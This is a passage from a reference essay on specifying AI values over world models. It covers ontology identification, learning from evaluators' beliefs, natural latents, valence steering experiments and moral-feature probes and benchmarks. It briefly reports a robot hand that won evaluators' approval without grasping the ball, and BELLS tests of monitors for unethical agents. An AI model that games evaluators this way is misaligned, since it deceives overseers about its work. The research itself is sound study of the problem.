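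This could easily happen with moral features. If a new hospital model splits "treated" into "treated with consent" and "treated without consent", but the difference affects neither what happens next nor what the sensors show, the best map sends both to "treated" and gives them the same utility. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, defines it only for models with finitely many states and unchanged sensors and actions, and notes that it is too slow for large models.

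### A goal as simple as diamond

A thought experiment by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, poses the problem without the vagueness of moral words. The goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, measured by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent has unlimited computing power.

Even so, the utility function is hard to write. A theoretical agent called AIXI considers every program that might be generating its sensory inputs and gives more weight to those that predict well. One of these programs might contain a model of the world accurate down to the atom. We could read its predictions about the agent's webcam because we know the webcam's format, but we would have no general way to read off the number of diamonds in the modeled world.

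A designer could instead restrict the agent to hypotheses in a known format, in which the universe consists of classical atoms, the number 6 stands for carbon and each atom has a list of its neighbors. Counting diamond is then easy. But the real universe isn't made of classical atoms, and the agent can't represent the nuclear physics its experiments reveal. Its simplest remaining hypothesis is that a gigantic computer, itself made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the webcam. The agent would try to make diamonds in the universe that contains this computer, and its behavior in ours would be unpredictable.

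The common-sense answer is that a carbon atom turned out to be a nucleus with six protons plus its electrons, and that the agent should count those. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding" and reports no known formula for it. There is also more than one way to do it. Carbon-14 has six protons but two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, and the old definition doesn't settle whether it counts, because that definition treated carbon as having no parts. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone may know every relevant fact about a chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide how much its capacities matter, so translating "person" into terms of brain regions involves a moral judgment.

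An agent would probably face this problem long before it discovered new physics. A realistic agent would think about wings when designing an airplane and atoms when doing chemistry, and it might find a more efficient way to represent either. To ask its programmers what they meant, it would also have to find them in its new model.

### People's values depend on their own models

So far the designer has known which variable the goal refers to. In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that human values raise the same problem, because they too are defined over a model. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, which are latent variables that they infer from the light that reaches their eyes. They care about the variables themselves rather than their estimates of them, so someone who wants a missing friend to be living happily wouldn't be satisfied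 with a false belief that the friend is happy. People may also value the happiness of others they will never meet or even think about.

Suppose an AI asks a person to rank two possible worlds from pictures, and a genocide is taking place in one of them. If the pictures don't show it, the person will probably rank the worlds about equally. If some pictures show mass graves, most likely in news broadcasts, the person will rank that world low, but the AI may conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news. Asking the person to rank the AI's actions instead doesn't help much, because the person can't foresee what the actions will lead to. Watching the person's own choices doesn't help much either. Those choices depend on the person's estimates, so the AI can't learn from them how the person would want errors in those estimates handled. It also can't learn how much the person cares about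 people whom the choices can't affect.

If an AI trying to help a person plans with that person's model, its predictions will therefore be as bad as theirs, but if it plans with its own, the variables the person cares about may be missing. Wentworth's extreme example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts, which have no counterpart in any better model. The AI could leave the ghosts out, but this is riskier if the person also thinks that people should be honest because their ancestors' ghosts are watching. Deleting the ghosts would then remove the person's reason for honesty, and the person might have no settled view about what should replace it. Trees are a more hopeful case because the pattern exists in the world, so even an alien could notice that examining one tree gives information about others.

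### Reading feedback through the evaluator's beliefs

Developers commonly teach AI systems what people want by having people rate the systems' behavior, and the ratings reflect what the raters think happened. In one early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating such a rating as a judgment of what the evaluator believed happened. If we know the evaluator thought the hand had grasped the ball, the approval is good evidence that they want the hand to grasp the ball.

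In their formal setup, the feature map $\phi$ returns the strength of each feature. They call this function the human's "ontology", which is a narrower use of the word than usual. The strengths are the true ones, including those the human couldn't work out, such as whether a long proof is correct. The human's values are a list of weights $w$, one for each feature. After an observation $o$, the evaluator believes that the features have strengths $\epsilon(o)$, which may be wrong. The true value of a trajectory and the evaluator's rating of an observation are then

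$$G(\tau)=\phi(\tau)\cdot w \qquad\text{and}\qquad F(o)=\epsilon(o)\cdot w$$

Assume for now that the learner knows $\phi$, $\epsilon$ and all the ratings, and has to infer $G$. Adding a list of numbers $d$ to the weights leaves every rating unchanged if $\epsilon(o)\cdot d=0$ for every observation. The ratings therefore determine $G$ only up to the functions in the set

$$\text{Amb}=\{\,\phi(\cdot)\cdot d \;:\; \epsilon(o)\cdot d=0\ \text{for every } o\,\}$$

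Lang and Forré call this set the ambiguity. It contains only the zero function if the true features of every possible trajectory are a weighted sum of feature lists that the evaluator has believed in. If the learner knows nothing about the weights in advance, this condition is also necessary.

Suppose an evaluator watches footage of three farms. The evaluator's true weights on the two relevant features are 1 for food production and −4 for animal suffering. The suffering happens off camera, so the evaluator never believes there is any.

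| Footage | True food, suffering | Believed food, suffering | Rating | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm A | 10, 0 | 10, 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Farm B | 12, 3 | 12, 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Farm C | 8, 1 | 8, 0 | 8 | 4 |

The ratings show that the weight on food is 1, but the weight on suffering, $v$, could be anything, because it is multiplied by zero in every rating. Farm B's inferred value is $12+3v$, which is 0 if $v=-4$, 12 if $v=0$ and 24 if $v=4$. The feedback fits someone who hates suffering, someone who doesn't care about it and someone who enjoys it. In a similar example by Lang and Forré, a reviewer overlooks a vulnerability in some code, and one of the value functions that fit the reviewer's feedback rewards vulnerabilities.

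A learner that ignores the evaluator's beliefs makes a worse mistake. It compares the ratings with the true features, finds that weights of 1 and 0 fit all three farms exactly, and infers that the evaluator doesn't care about suffering. A learner that models those beliefs at least remains uncertain about whether the evaluator cares.

One more clip can solve the problem. Suppose the evaluator sees a limping hen at farm D, believes the food is 10 and the suffering 2, and gives a rating of 2. Then $10+2v=2$, so $v=-4$. The learner can now give farm B its correct value of 0, although the evaluator still thinks nothing is wrong there. Even if the evaluator is wrong about farm D and the hen limps without being in pain, the learner can still infer from the rating how much the evaluator minds suffering.

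The learner needs an accurate account of what the evaluator believed. If it assumes the evaluator saw 4 units of suffering at farm D, it will infer a weight of −2, value farm B at 6, and wrongly rank farm B above a farm that produces 5 units of food without suffering.

So far the example also assumes that the learner can detect the suffering at farm B, which is the hard part. Lang and Forré relax this by letting the learner use features of its own. Suppose its model describes farms by food, injuries and confinement, and what the evaluator calls suffering is the sum of injuries and confinement. Then a linear function translates the learner's features into the evaluator's:

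$$(\text{food},\ \text{injuries},\ \text{confinement})\ \mapsto\ (\text{food},\ \text{injuries}+\text{confinement})$$

Lang and Forré prove that if a single linear function translates both the true features and the believed ones, the learner's features can express every combination of values and feedback that the evaluator's can. The learner can then infer the right values without the evaluator's list of features, provided its own ambiguity vanishes. The translation must be linear, though, and no linear function of injuries and confinement would give suffering if suffering were the larger of the two.

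More detailed features may also need more feedback. Suppose the evaluator believed that farm D had one unit of injuries and one of confinement. From the rating of 2, the learner can infer that the weights on injuries and confinement add up to −8, but not how the −8 is divided between them. It therefore can't assign a definite value to a farm that confines its animals without injuring them, although it could have done so with the evaluator's own two features.

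The learner could get a rating for a farm with injuries only, or it could assume equal weights. Lang and Forré show how such an assumption helps in a small grid where an evaluator watches a hand press a button. The evaluator's view leaves some ambiguity, which disappears if the learner assumes that mirror-image situations have the same value. The moral counterpart would be impartiality. If equal suffering matters equally no matter who suffers, ratings of one person's suffering determine the weight on everyone's. But impartiality is a moral claim, and anyone who thinks parents owe more to their own children would reject it, at least as a rule for parents.

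Lang and Forré suggest putting the theory into practice by adapting large pretrained models to supply both the features and the beliefs. One reason to think this could work is that sparse autoencoders, a tool for analyzing neural networks, find linear maps from the internal activity of language models to features that people can interpret. Studies that probe the models are needed to test whether those features include the morally relevant ones.

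### Concepts that another model must contain

Lang and Forré's theorem says what follows if a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when an agent can be sure that one does. Alice and Bob each have a model with its own latent variables. They make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and in each model the latent variables account for everything that connects the two parts. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's latent variable determines hers, whichever one he uses. She has it exactly when her latent variable $\Lambda$ meets two conditions:

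- **Mediation:** once we know $\Lambda$, $X_1$ tells us nothing more about $X_2$.
- **Redundancy:** we can work out $\Lambda$ from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium closely approximates one. A thermometer in either of two distant regions gives the temperature of both, and once we know it, learning the positions of the molecules in one region doesn't help us predict those in the other.

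The informal proof starts from Bob's latent variable, which mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$ and so contains all the information they share. Alice's variable can be worked out from either part, so it belongs to that shared information, and Bob's variable must determine it. Conversely, Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent variable, since each trivially accounts for its own connection with the other. A guarantee that Bob's variable determines Alice's must cover both choices, so each part alone must determine Alice's variable. The result also holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

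An informal essay also titled *Natural Latents* uses coin flips to show when such variables exist. Three flips of a coin with unknown bias have no natural latent. The flips are independent given the bias, but a single flip gives very little information about it. With two batches of 500 flips, either batch gives a good estimate of the bias, so the bias is approximately a natural latent.

Wentworth and Lorell work through a related case numerically, with two batches of 1,000 flips and every bias equally likely at the start. Suppose Alice thinks only about whether most flips in a batch land heads. The two batches nearly always have the same majority. Someone who has seen the second batch has only 0.058 bits of uncertainty left about the majority in the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip, and most of that comes from coins with a bias close to one half. The theorem then guarantees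 that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. Alice can therefore find her concept in the model of Bob, who thinks in terms of bias. Bob can't find the bias in Alice's model, because a majority of heads doesn't tell him whether the coin lands heads 60% or 90% of the time.

Wellbeing does not meet the theorem's conditions. Let $X_1$ be what a person says about their life and $X_2$ what they do. Some people say they are fine whatever happens, so what they say doesn't determine their wellbeing, and redundancy fails. The second half of the theorem then implies that wellbeing can't be recovered from some allowed model, in this case one that stores only what people say. Mediation is doubtful too, since a stoical upbringing may affect both what people say and what they do, even when their wellbeing is the same.

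Consent has a similar problem, because a patient's signature looks the same whether or not somebody threatened the patient. Desert seems harder still, because what people deserve depends partly on a standard for judging what they did. Two agents might make identical predictions about everything and still disagree about that standard.

The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't prove that a given model lacks these features. Choosing different observables might also help. In the informal essay's example, one dog may have only three legs, but any 1,000 or 10,000 randomly chosen dogs give a decent picture of dogs in general. Similarly, any large group of people might show how wellbeing is usually connected with speech, health and behavior. That would help locate the concept in a model, but a value function also needs each person's level of wellbeing, which may still be uncertain.

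There is little work on such cases yet. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, criticizes writing about natural latents for relying on examples like gases, dogs and coins, and very rarely discussing anything like friendship, loyalty or goodness. It proposes monogamy and consciousness as test cases but doesn't analyze them. A reply to the post adds that approval is part of the meaning of words such as "honesty" and "flourishing". People hesitate to call an ambush in wartime dishonest partly because they think it may be justified. If so, an agent with different moral views would count different acts as honest, however well it predicted people's behavior.

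The way people learn ordinary words is a reason for more optimism. According to the informal essay, picking out an arbitrary yes-or-no rule for one-megabyte images would take roughly $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ labeled examples, yet people learn what "dog" means from one to five examples. Most of the learning must happen before anyone supplies a label, as different people notice the same patterns. If an AI has already picked out suffering as a pattern, a few labels might be enough to locate it. But the visible signs of suffering are also a pattern, and if an evaluator sees only the footage from farms A, B and C, their labels would fit the signs better than the suffering.

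### Sentience has no agreed labels

A vet could visit farm B and correct the evaluator's label, at least if everyone agrees that hens can suffer. No comparable expert can correct a label for sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. People agree that other people are sentient and rocks are not. A classifier trained on such cases could learn to detect sentience, but it could equally learn to detect a nervous system, avoidance of damage or talk about emotions. To find out which it learned, we would need cases that have some of these features but not others, such as a language model that talks about emotions but has no nervous system. People disagree about the right label for those cases.

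Asking a language model about its feelings is not much use, because its training may have taught it what to answer. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, look at its choices instead. They averaged a model's internal activity over passages describing pleasant states, such as contentment, and over passages describing unpleasant ones, such as dread. They used the difference between the two averages as a direction for valence, which is how good or bad a state is. Steering means adding a multiple of this direction to the model's activity while it runs.

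In the most informative version of the experiment, a model first writes short passages, without any steering, about two imaginary places with meaningless names such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". Berg and Kaiser then have it process the same text again and steer it only during the passages about one zone. They switch the steering off and ask the model which zone it would like to continue in. The words are identical in every condition, so the only difference is in the cache, where the model stores intermediate results from text it has already processed.

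Positive steering made models more likely to choose the steered zone and negative steering made them less likely to, in proportion to its strength. This effect was robust in five of the seven models, and steering along random directions had much smaller effects. In most models, steering barely changed how accurately they could repeat the passages, so it probably didn't work by garbling their memory of the text. In OLMo-2-32B, whose developers have released versions from several stages of training, the effect was nearly absent at first and emerged mainly when the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers.

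Berg and Kaiser also gave OLMo-2-32B a tool that removes the steering, without telling it what the steering did. It used the tool on about 35% of turns under full negative steering, 21% at half strength, 4–5% under positive steering and about 7% under random steering. In one conversation it wrote that as an AI it has no personal experiences, and removed the steering in the same turn. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with fixed text, because the model could see what it had written under steering and may have been reacting to its own gloomy words.

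These experiments show that an internal state with no trace in the text can push a model's choices in the direction expected of a good or bad state, but it is less clear whose state it is. When Berg and Kaiser rewrote the passages so that somebody called Maya visited the zones, steering her visits moved the model's own choice about as much as steering its own visits had, with a ratio between 0.99 and 1.08 in the three models they tested. Steering also changed which zone the models expected Sam to choose, although Sam had never been to either. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the state mainly becomes a property of the zone. A designer who used this direction to measure the model's suffering might therefore be measuring how bad the model takes a place to be.

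The results also don't show that anything feels good or bad to the model. Berg and Kaiser acknowledge this, and think that probably no behavioral result would show it. A skeptic can say that training simply linked positive representations to preferred outputs. Berg and Kaiser reply that reinforcement works similarly in animals, and nobody takes that as evidence that animals' states don't matter to them. This is a fair reply, but the case for animal sentience also rests on the nervous systems and evolutionary history that animals share with us, which language models lack.

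An agent that scores futures has to assign a probability to whether an AI system feels a given state. Suppose a plan brings people 50 units of wellbeing and puts 1,000 AI systems into a state that lowers the wellbeing of each by 1 unit if they feel it. If the agent's credence that they feel it is 10%, the plan's expected total is 50 − 100 = −50. At 1%, it is 50 − 10 = 40. The break-even point is 5%, and two people who accept every result in the study could reasonably hold credences on opposite sides of it. A theory on which desire satisfaction is what matters might instead count a system's attempts to leave the state, if they express a desire, whether or not the system feels anything. A feature map that serves both theories should therefore record the state's effects on the system's behavior separately from the probability that the system feels it.

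## Do current AI models represent morally relevant features?

An agent can take its moral features from a large pretrained model only if the model represents them. Researchers have looked for such features in the internal activity of language models and in what models write when they reason about a dilemma. The results are fairly encouraging for broad categories such as harm and fairness, but there is much less evidence about whether models represent the specific facts that a value function needs, such as who was harmed, how badly, and whether they consented.

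### What a linear probe can show

At each of its layers, a language model turns a passage into lists of numbers called activations. If a list has 2,048 numbers, each passage corresponds to a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions. A linear probe looks for a direction in this space that separates passages with some property from passages without it. It learns a list of weights $w$ and a number $b$ from labeled examples, and then predicts that a passage with activation $h$ has the property if

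$$w\cdot h+b>0$$

If the predictions are accurate for new passages, the activations contain information that goes with the property, and a simple calculation can extract it.

A probe can detect information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use to produce its answers. To test whether the model uses it, researchers shift the activations along the probe's direction and check whether the answers change.

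A probe may also respond to the words that usually describe a fact rather than to the fact itself. Suppose every violation of consent in the training examples contains the word "refused". A probe that has learned the word will wrongly report a violation in a passage where a patient refused a sedative and the nurse put it away. This probe and one that has learned about consent can both score 100% if "refused" appears in every test passage that describes a violation and in no others.

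High accuracy on the training examples means even less, because a linear probe in 2,048 dimensions can fit any labels, even random ones, for up to 2,049 points in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on). Evidence therefore has to come from accuracy on new examples.

### Moral foundations inside language models

Two 2026 studies use categories from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts people's moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (some versions add liberty).

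In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined 14 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each moral foundation, they collected about 200 short scenarios and compared the model's average activations on them with those on contrasting scenarios. This gave them a direction for each foundation, found the same way Berg and Kaiser found one for valence. They then measured how far Reddit posts lay along each direction. People had already labeled the posts by foundation, but the models received only the text.

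The directions separated the posts in all 35 combinations of a foundation and a base model (one trained only to predict text), but how well they did so varied a lot. In the weakest cases, a post with the right label scored higher than a comparison post only a little over 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Authority was typically the easiest foundation to separate and loyalty the hardest. Yu and colleagues report each result at the layer where the separation is largest, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic.

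The later training that turns a base model into an assistant changed these directions. It made care much easier to separate in Llama-3.1-8B but made all five foundations harder to separate in Qwen2.5-7B. A designer who has found a moral feature in one version of a model would therefore have to check it again in the next.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect what models do, by steering each model along them while it filled in a questionnaire about moral concerns. In 68 of 70 cases, the answers on the matching foundation moved roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering. This is good evidence that models use the directions to answer general questions about morality, but weaker evidence that they use them to work out what happened in a particular case, which is what a feature map does.

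*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined how the directions relate to each other in three smaller models from the OLMo family. It used pairs of sentences, one with moral content and one neutral but similar in length and topic. Each probe was trained on 32 pairs and tested on 8. All six probes reached 100% accuracy at some layer of the main model, but with only 16 test sentences each, a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%.

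The angles between the directions are more informative. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. The average cosine between pairs of moral directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic, that Reblitz-Richardson treated in the same way. So the six foundations have something in common, though the models don't have a single detector for "this is about morality". What the foundations share may be emotional rather than moral, since sentences about cruelty and betrayal are also upsetting, and the study didn't include the comparison that would separate the two.

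Reblitz-Richardson also used a separate set of 30 published scenarios to find directions for the same six foundations in OLMo-2 7B. The cosines between these directions and the original ones were between 0.07 and 0.21. Random directions in that model would give about 0.02, so the two sets of directions agree to some extent, but a cosine of 0.2 is still an angle of 78 degrees. Much of the gap could be noise, because the second dataset had only five scenarios per foundation. Even so, the "care direction" found with one dataset may be quite different from the one found with another.

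The second result concerns the threshold $b$. Probes for authority and loyalty trained on short statements did little better than chance on longer stories about dilemmas. Within matched pairs, though, their directions still scored the moral text above the neutral one more than 90% of the time. The general level of the scores had shifted, so scores from the two kinds of text can't be compared directly. A value function that compares a two-line description of one future with a two-page description of another would have this problem, because a higher harm score might only reflect the style of the description.

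A more basic limit is that a category of moral concern doesn't specify who was hurt or how badly, and most of the theories in this reference require at least one of these details. A probe for care detects that a passage involves harm or protection, but "Ann hurt Ben" and "Ben hurt Ann" involve care equally, as do a bruise and a broken back.

### When one kind of good leaks into another

A feature map has to keep its features separate because different value functions weigh them differently. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested whether language models represent moral goodness separately from good grammar and economic value.

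One study used 17 sentences about actions that ranged from very wrong to very admirable, each written in four versions with more and more grammatical errors. People rated the morality and grammar of these 68 sentences almost independently, with a correlation of 0.05 between their average ratings. For Qwen2.5 7B's ratings, the correlation was 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a grammatically perfect sentence about abandoning one's children, and 9.29 to an equally grammatical one about paying for clean water with retirement savings.

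To test whether models confuse economic value with morality, Cho and colleagues added an object to the background of each sentence. For example, someone donates a kidney and notices the nurse's watch, which costs $25 in one version and $7,500 in another. Qwen3 235B's ratings of economic value correlated 0.60 with the object's actual price and 0.53 with people's moral ratings of the action. The closed models in the study didn't significantly confuse morality with grammar, but some did confuse it with economic value. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's economic ratings correlated 0.78 with price and 0.28 with morality.

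The economic result needs some caution. The models rated whole sentences, and no people did the same task, so a model may sometimes have rated the deed instead of the watch. That explanation doesn't work for the grammar result, where people rated the same sentences.

Moral value influenced the models' grammar and economic ratings, but grammar and price had little effect on their moral ratings, which closely matched people's. Cho and colleagues also reversed the moral component of the activations while models rated grammar and economic value. In Qwen2.5 7B, this raised the correlation between economic ratings and actual prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55 and improved the grammar ratings too, so the moral information had been interfering with both judgments.

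An agent comparing moral theories could go badly wrong if its estimates of wellbeing are also affected by dishonesty. Suppose plan A brings people 100 units of wellbeing, and plan B brings them 110 but breaks a promise. A theory that counts only total wellbeing prefers B. A theory that also deducts 15 for the broken promise prefers A, by 100 to 95. Now suppose the feature map marks B's wellbeing down by 20%, to 88, because the plan is dishonest. Both theories then prefer A. The agent would wrongly conclude that the theories agree, and it would have counted the broken promise against B even under the theory that gives promises no weight.

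Cho and colleagues didn't test ratings of wellbeing, so this remains a conjecture. But wellbeing seems more closely related to moral goodness than the price of a watch is, so I would be surprised if a model that confuses price with moral goodness kept wellbeing entirely separate from it.

### Half a million labeled scenes

Probing and training a feature map both require labeled examples. The largest early effort to label moral features in whole courses of events was MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues released in 2023. It consists of 134 text games in which the player reads a scene and chooses one of several actions to reach the next. Each of the 572,322 scenes has labels for ethical violations such as physical harm, lying and trespassing, and the benchmark also measures how far an agent seeks power and lowers other people's wellbeing. Language models labeled the scenes, and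 Pan and colleagues reported that the models did this better than human annotators.

That comparison is evidence that the labels describe the text accurately, but it can't show that they are right about anything the text leaves out, such as the feelings of a character who never speaks. And if language models tend to miss some kind of moral wrong, a feature map trained on their labels will probably miss it too.

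*BELLS* (Dorn, Variengien and colleagues, 2024) used the games to test software that monitors AI agents, and the tests show that some moral features are hard to capture scene by scene. One playthrough takes about a hundred steps. An agent may make a commitment at step 3 and ignore it at step 30, when the text no longer mentions it. A detector that reads one step at a time can't find the breach, and neither can anyone who labels step 30 without knowing about step 3. Ann's promise about the car poses the same problem in a much shorter story.

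Judging an agent's choice also requires knowing its alternatives, since in some scenes every available action is harmful and the agent may have taken the best or the worst of them. Dorn and colleagues added up all the violations at each step to get a single harm score, and found that the scores depended heavily on the game. *Death Collector* offers few harmless actions, so even an agent instructed to behave ethically builds up a high score there. A sum of violations also has the same defect as the dam's total wellbeing, because we can't recover the lies from it to apply a theory that counts lying as wrong but not trespassing.

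Dorn and colleagues built a detector that could tell, after 80 steps, whether an agent had been instructed to behave unethically. It scored 0.97 on a measure where 1 is perfect. But recognizing a thoroughly unethical agent after that many steps is much easier than finding the one step at which an otherwise decent agent broke a promise.

### Noticing what matters

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Almost all of the papers present scenarios in which the morally relevant features already stand out. They found only one that gave models a raw stream of information and left them to find the relevant details.

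The dam example shows the difference. In a typical test, the model is told that the dam will provide power for 1,000 people and force 100 others from their homes, and is then asked whether to build it. In a test of noticing, the model would get the authority's files, including a survey map that shows some huts in the valley and a register that lists no residents there. A model could do very well on the first test and still fail to notice from the map and register that unlisted people might live in the valley.

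Snoswell and colleagues call this ability moral sensitivity. A third of the papers test it, some only indirectly, by changing a scenario and checking whether the answer changes. Only three papers test whether a model can tell when it needs more information. All but one of the papers ask for a verdict, and 52 compare the answers with a reference standard, such as the majority view of crowd workers. Agreement with a reference verdict is weak evidence that a model represents morally relevant features, because the model can reach the expected answer for the wrong reasons.

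*MoReBench* (2025) comes closer to testing the features. Fifty-three people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 scenarios. Each criterion describes one thing a good answer should include or avoid, and has a weight between −3 and 3. The largest group, nearly 39%, concerns identifying relevant considerations. A language model then checks other models' written reasoning against the criteria.

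On average, the 14 models satisfied 52.7% of the criteria for identifying considerations. A typical scenario has about nine such criteria, so a typical model missed about four. The models averaged 47.9% on the criteria for weighing considerations against each other logically and 81.1% on those for avoiding harmful advice. In one scenario about using AI in mental health care, Gemini 2.5 Flash overlooked the patients.

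These numbers probably understate how well the models represented morally relevant features. For the closed models, the benchmark graded summaries because the full reasoning wasn't available, and a summary can omit considerations that the full reasoning included. Careful essays by human experts scored only 0.53 to 0.55 out of 1 on the benchmark's overall measure, so a perfect score isn't a reasonable expectation. The models also date from 2025, and much stronger ones are now available.

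*MoReBench* therefore also checks whether a model finds considerations that the question doesn't list. But its scenarios average about 195 words and each describes a dilemma, so the model is given both the moral problem and all the information it needs. An agent that searches through thousands of predicted futures has to find both itself.

### Reasoning under one theory at a time

*MoReBench* also includes 150 scenarios in which the model has to reason strictly within one of five moral theories, which is close to what a morally uncertain agent has to do. Models averaged 65.9 on Kantian ethics and 64.8 on Bentham's utilitarianism, but 58.0 on Aristotle's virtue ethics and 56.7 on a contract theory based on mutual advantage. Scores also varied widely between models, ranging from 27.9 to 74.7 on virtue ethics.

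If these gaps carry over to scoring, the agent's scores would be less reliable under some theories than under others. Its final choice would then depend partly on how well the model had learned each theory, not only on the agent's credences.

When models aren't told which moral theory to use, they mix several. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026), three models reasoned about moral questions in four steps. At each step, a separate language model divided 100 points among the same five theories according to how much the reasoning relied on each. The leading theory changed in 55% to 58% of the transitions between steps, and only about one answer in six kept the same leading theory throughout. Many of these changes may be small, because the leading theory averaged only 23 to 29 points at each step. An even split would give each theory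 20, so a shift of a few points can produce a new leader.

In a related experiment with six OpenAI models, Huang and colleagues found that requiring the models to use a single moral theory lowered accuracy from 60.8% to 53.4%. The correct answers came from ordinary people's judgments, and a strict Kantian or utilitarian ought to disagree with those fairly often, so the drop doesn't show that the models applied the theories badly.

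The models' activations also contain some information about which theory a model is using. Probes in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B predicted the division of points with 17% to 22% less error than a baseline that used only the step number. The improvement is modest and concerns the kind of argument the model is making, not the facts of the case.

### Do stated consequences change decisions?

If a model judges actions by their results, one might expect its decisions to change when it is told what the results will be. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) gave 14 models 100 everyday dilemmas with two options each. The models saw each dilemma in two versions, one with only the situation and the options, and one that also described a bad consequence of each option.

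Most decisions stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answer in 84% of the dilemmas, and the figures for other models were mostly between 73% and 97%. (Gemma 2 9B never changed its answer, but it answered both versions of only nine dilemmas.)

The result doesn't show how much weight the models give to consequences, because the added text can describe outcomes a model had already predicted. In one dilemma, a teacher has seen a close friend bullying students and has to decide whether to report it. The added text says that if the teacher stays silent, the bullying will get worse and the teacher will lose their job, and that reporting it will end the friendship. Most readers could have guessed nearly all of this. A perfect consequentialist who had already predicted these outcomes would give the same answer with or without the added text, and so would a model that follows the rule "report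 bullying" regardless of the consequences.

A change of answer wouldn't settle the question either, because the extra paragraph may have given the model new information about the results or made one of the options more prominent.

A more informative test would state unexpected consequences. Suppose the text said that the friend is leaving the school tomorrow anyway, and that a report would expose the bullied students to public ridicule. A model that judges by results should be much more willing to stay silent, while a model that follows the rule should still report. Repeating this with different consequences would show how much weight the model gives to predicted results, but not how well it makes such predictions itself.

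The main experiment of Shafiei and colleagues separates a fact from its wording more directly. They told models the gender and ethnicity of the people in each dilemma, either as a plain label or through a logic puzzle with a single solution. The models nearly always solved the puzzle, so they had the same information in both versions. Yet when they had to infer gender and ethnicity, they decided against the option that was better for the person described 4.4 percentage points more often on average.

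Shafiei and colleagues found that the effort of solving a puzzle explains most of this effect in smaller open models, but that the visibility of the label matters more in the most advanced models they tested. A few models, including GPT-4o, moved in the opposite direction. Whether effort or visibility matters more, for a feature map this means that a model can represent a fact and still weight it differently depending on how it received the fact. Predicted futures rarely come with labels, so an agent will have to infer most of the facts that matter.

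### Which features have evidence behind them

The evidence is uneven across the features that moral theories ask for.

| Feature | Evidence in language models | What remains untested or difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Harm and care | Probes, steering and scene labels | Who is harmed, how badly, and compared with what |
| Fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity | Probes and steering | Whether different datasets pick out the same feature |
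| Deception and promises | Scene labels for lying | Promises that someone breaks many steps later |
| Motives and character | Reasoning under virtue ethics, with large gaps between models | Whether activations record a character's real motive |
| Consent and entitlements | Little beyond their role in particular dilemmas | Whether a model can tell valid consent from a signature under threat |
| Each person's level of wellbeing | Little, since the probes detect topics and not amounts | Comparisons between people, and the zero level |
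| Who will exist | None in these studies | Whether the same people exist in two futures |

The best-covered features are those that people often name when they write about right and wrong. This is partly because researchers need labeled text, and passages about cruelty are easier to collect than passages in which the only relevant fact is that a later generation consists of different people. A gap in the table therefore doesn't mean that models lack the feature. For example, a language model may well represent consent in great detail even if no one has published a good test of it.

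A useful test would use pairs of stories that differ in one morally relevant fact but are otherwise as similar as possible in emotional tone and vocabulary. For consent, the same words of agreement could come before an operation in one story and after it in the other. A probe that separates such pairs in new settings, such as hospitals or house sales, would be much stronger evidence that a model represents morally relevant features than one that separates upsetting sentences from neutral ones.

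Almost all of this evidence comes from text. Only five of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed used any other kind of data. The results may not carry over to world models that predict video or a robot's surroundings, because in text a writer has already interpreted the scene. Someone who writes "she took the money he had left for the nurse" has identified an owner, an intention and a theft, where a camera would record only a hand, a table and some banknotes. A language model learns from billions of such descriptions, but a video model only has to predict how the hand and the banknotes will move.

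Some moral features should be easier to find in video than others. Representing injuries helps a model predict how people move, since an injured person moves differently. Representing who owns the money helps much less, unless ownership affects what people do in the few seconds or minutes the model predicts. One could have a language model describe the video model's predicted scenes and then apply a feature map to the descriptions. But the language model could describe only what the video model had predicted, which might not include an earlier conversation in which the owner gave the money away.

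## How well, and how far ahead, can the outcomes be predicted?

A model may represent injuries, promises and consent in detail and still be wrong about which of them a plan will bring about. An agent that chooses between plans needs to predict how an action would affect a moral feature, for example how much a tax cut would raise poor people's wellbeing. Most published tests measure an easier skill, either predicting a moral feature when nobody intervenes or predicting how actions affect things of little moral importance.

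### How satisfied are people with their lives?

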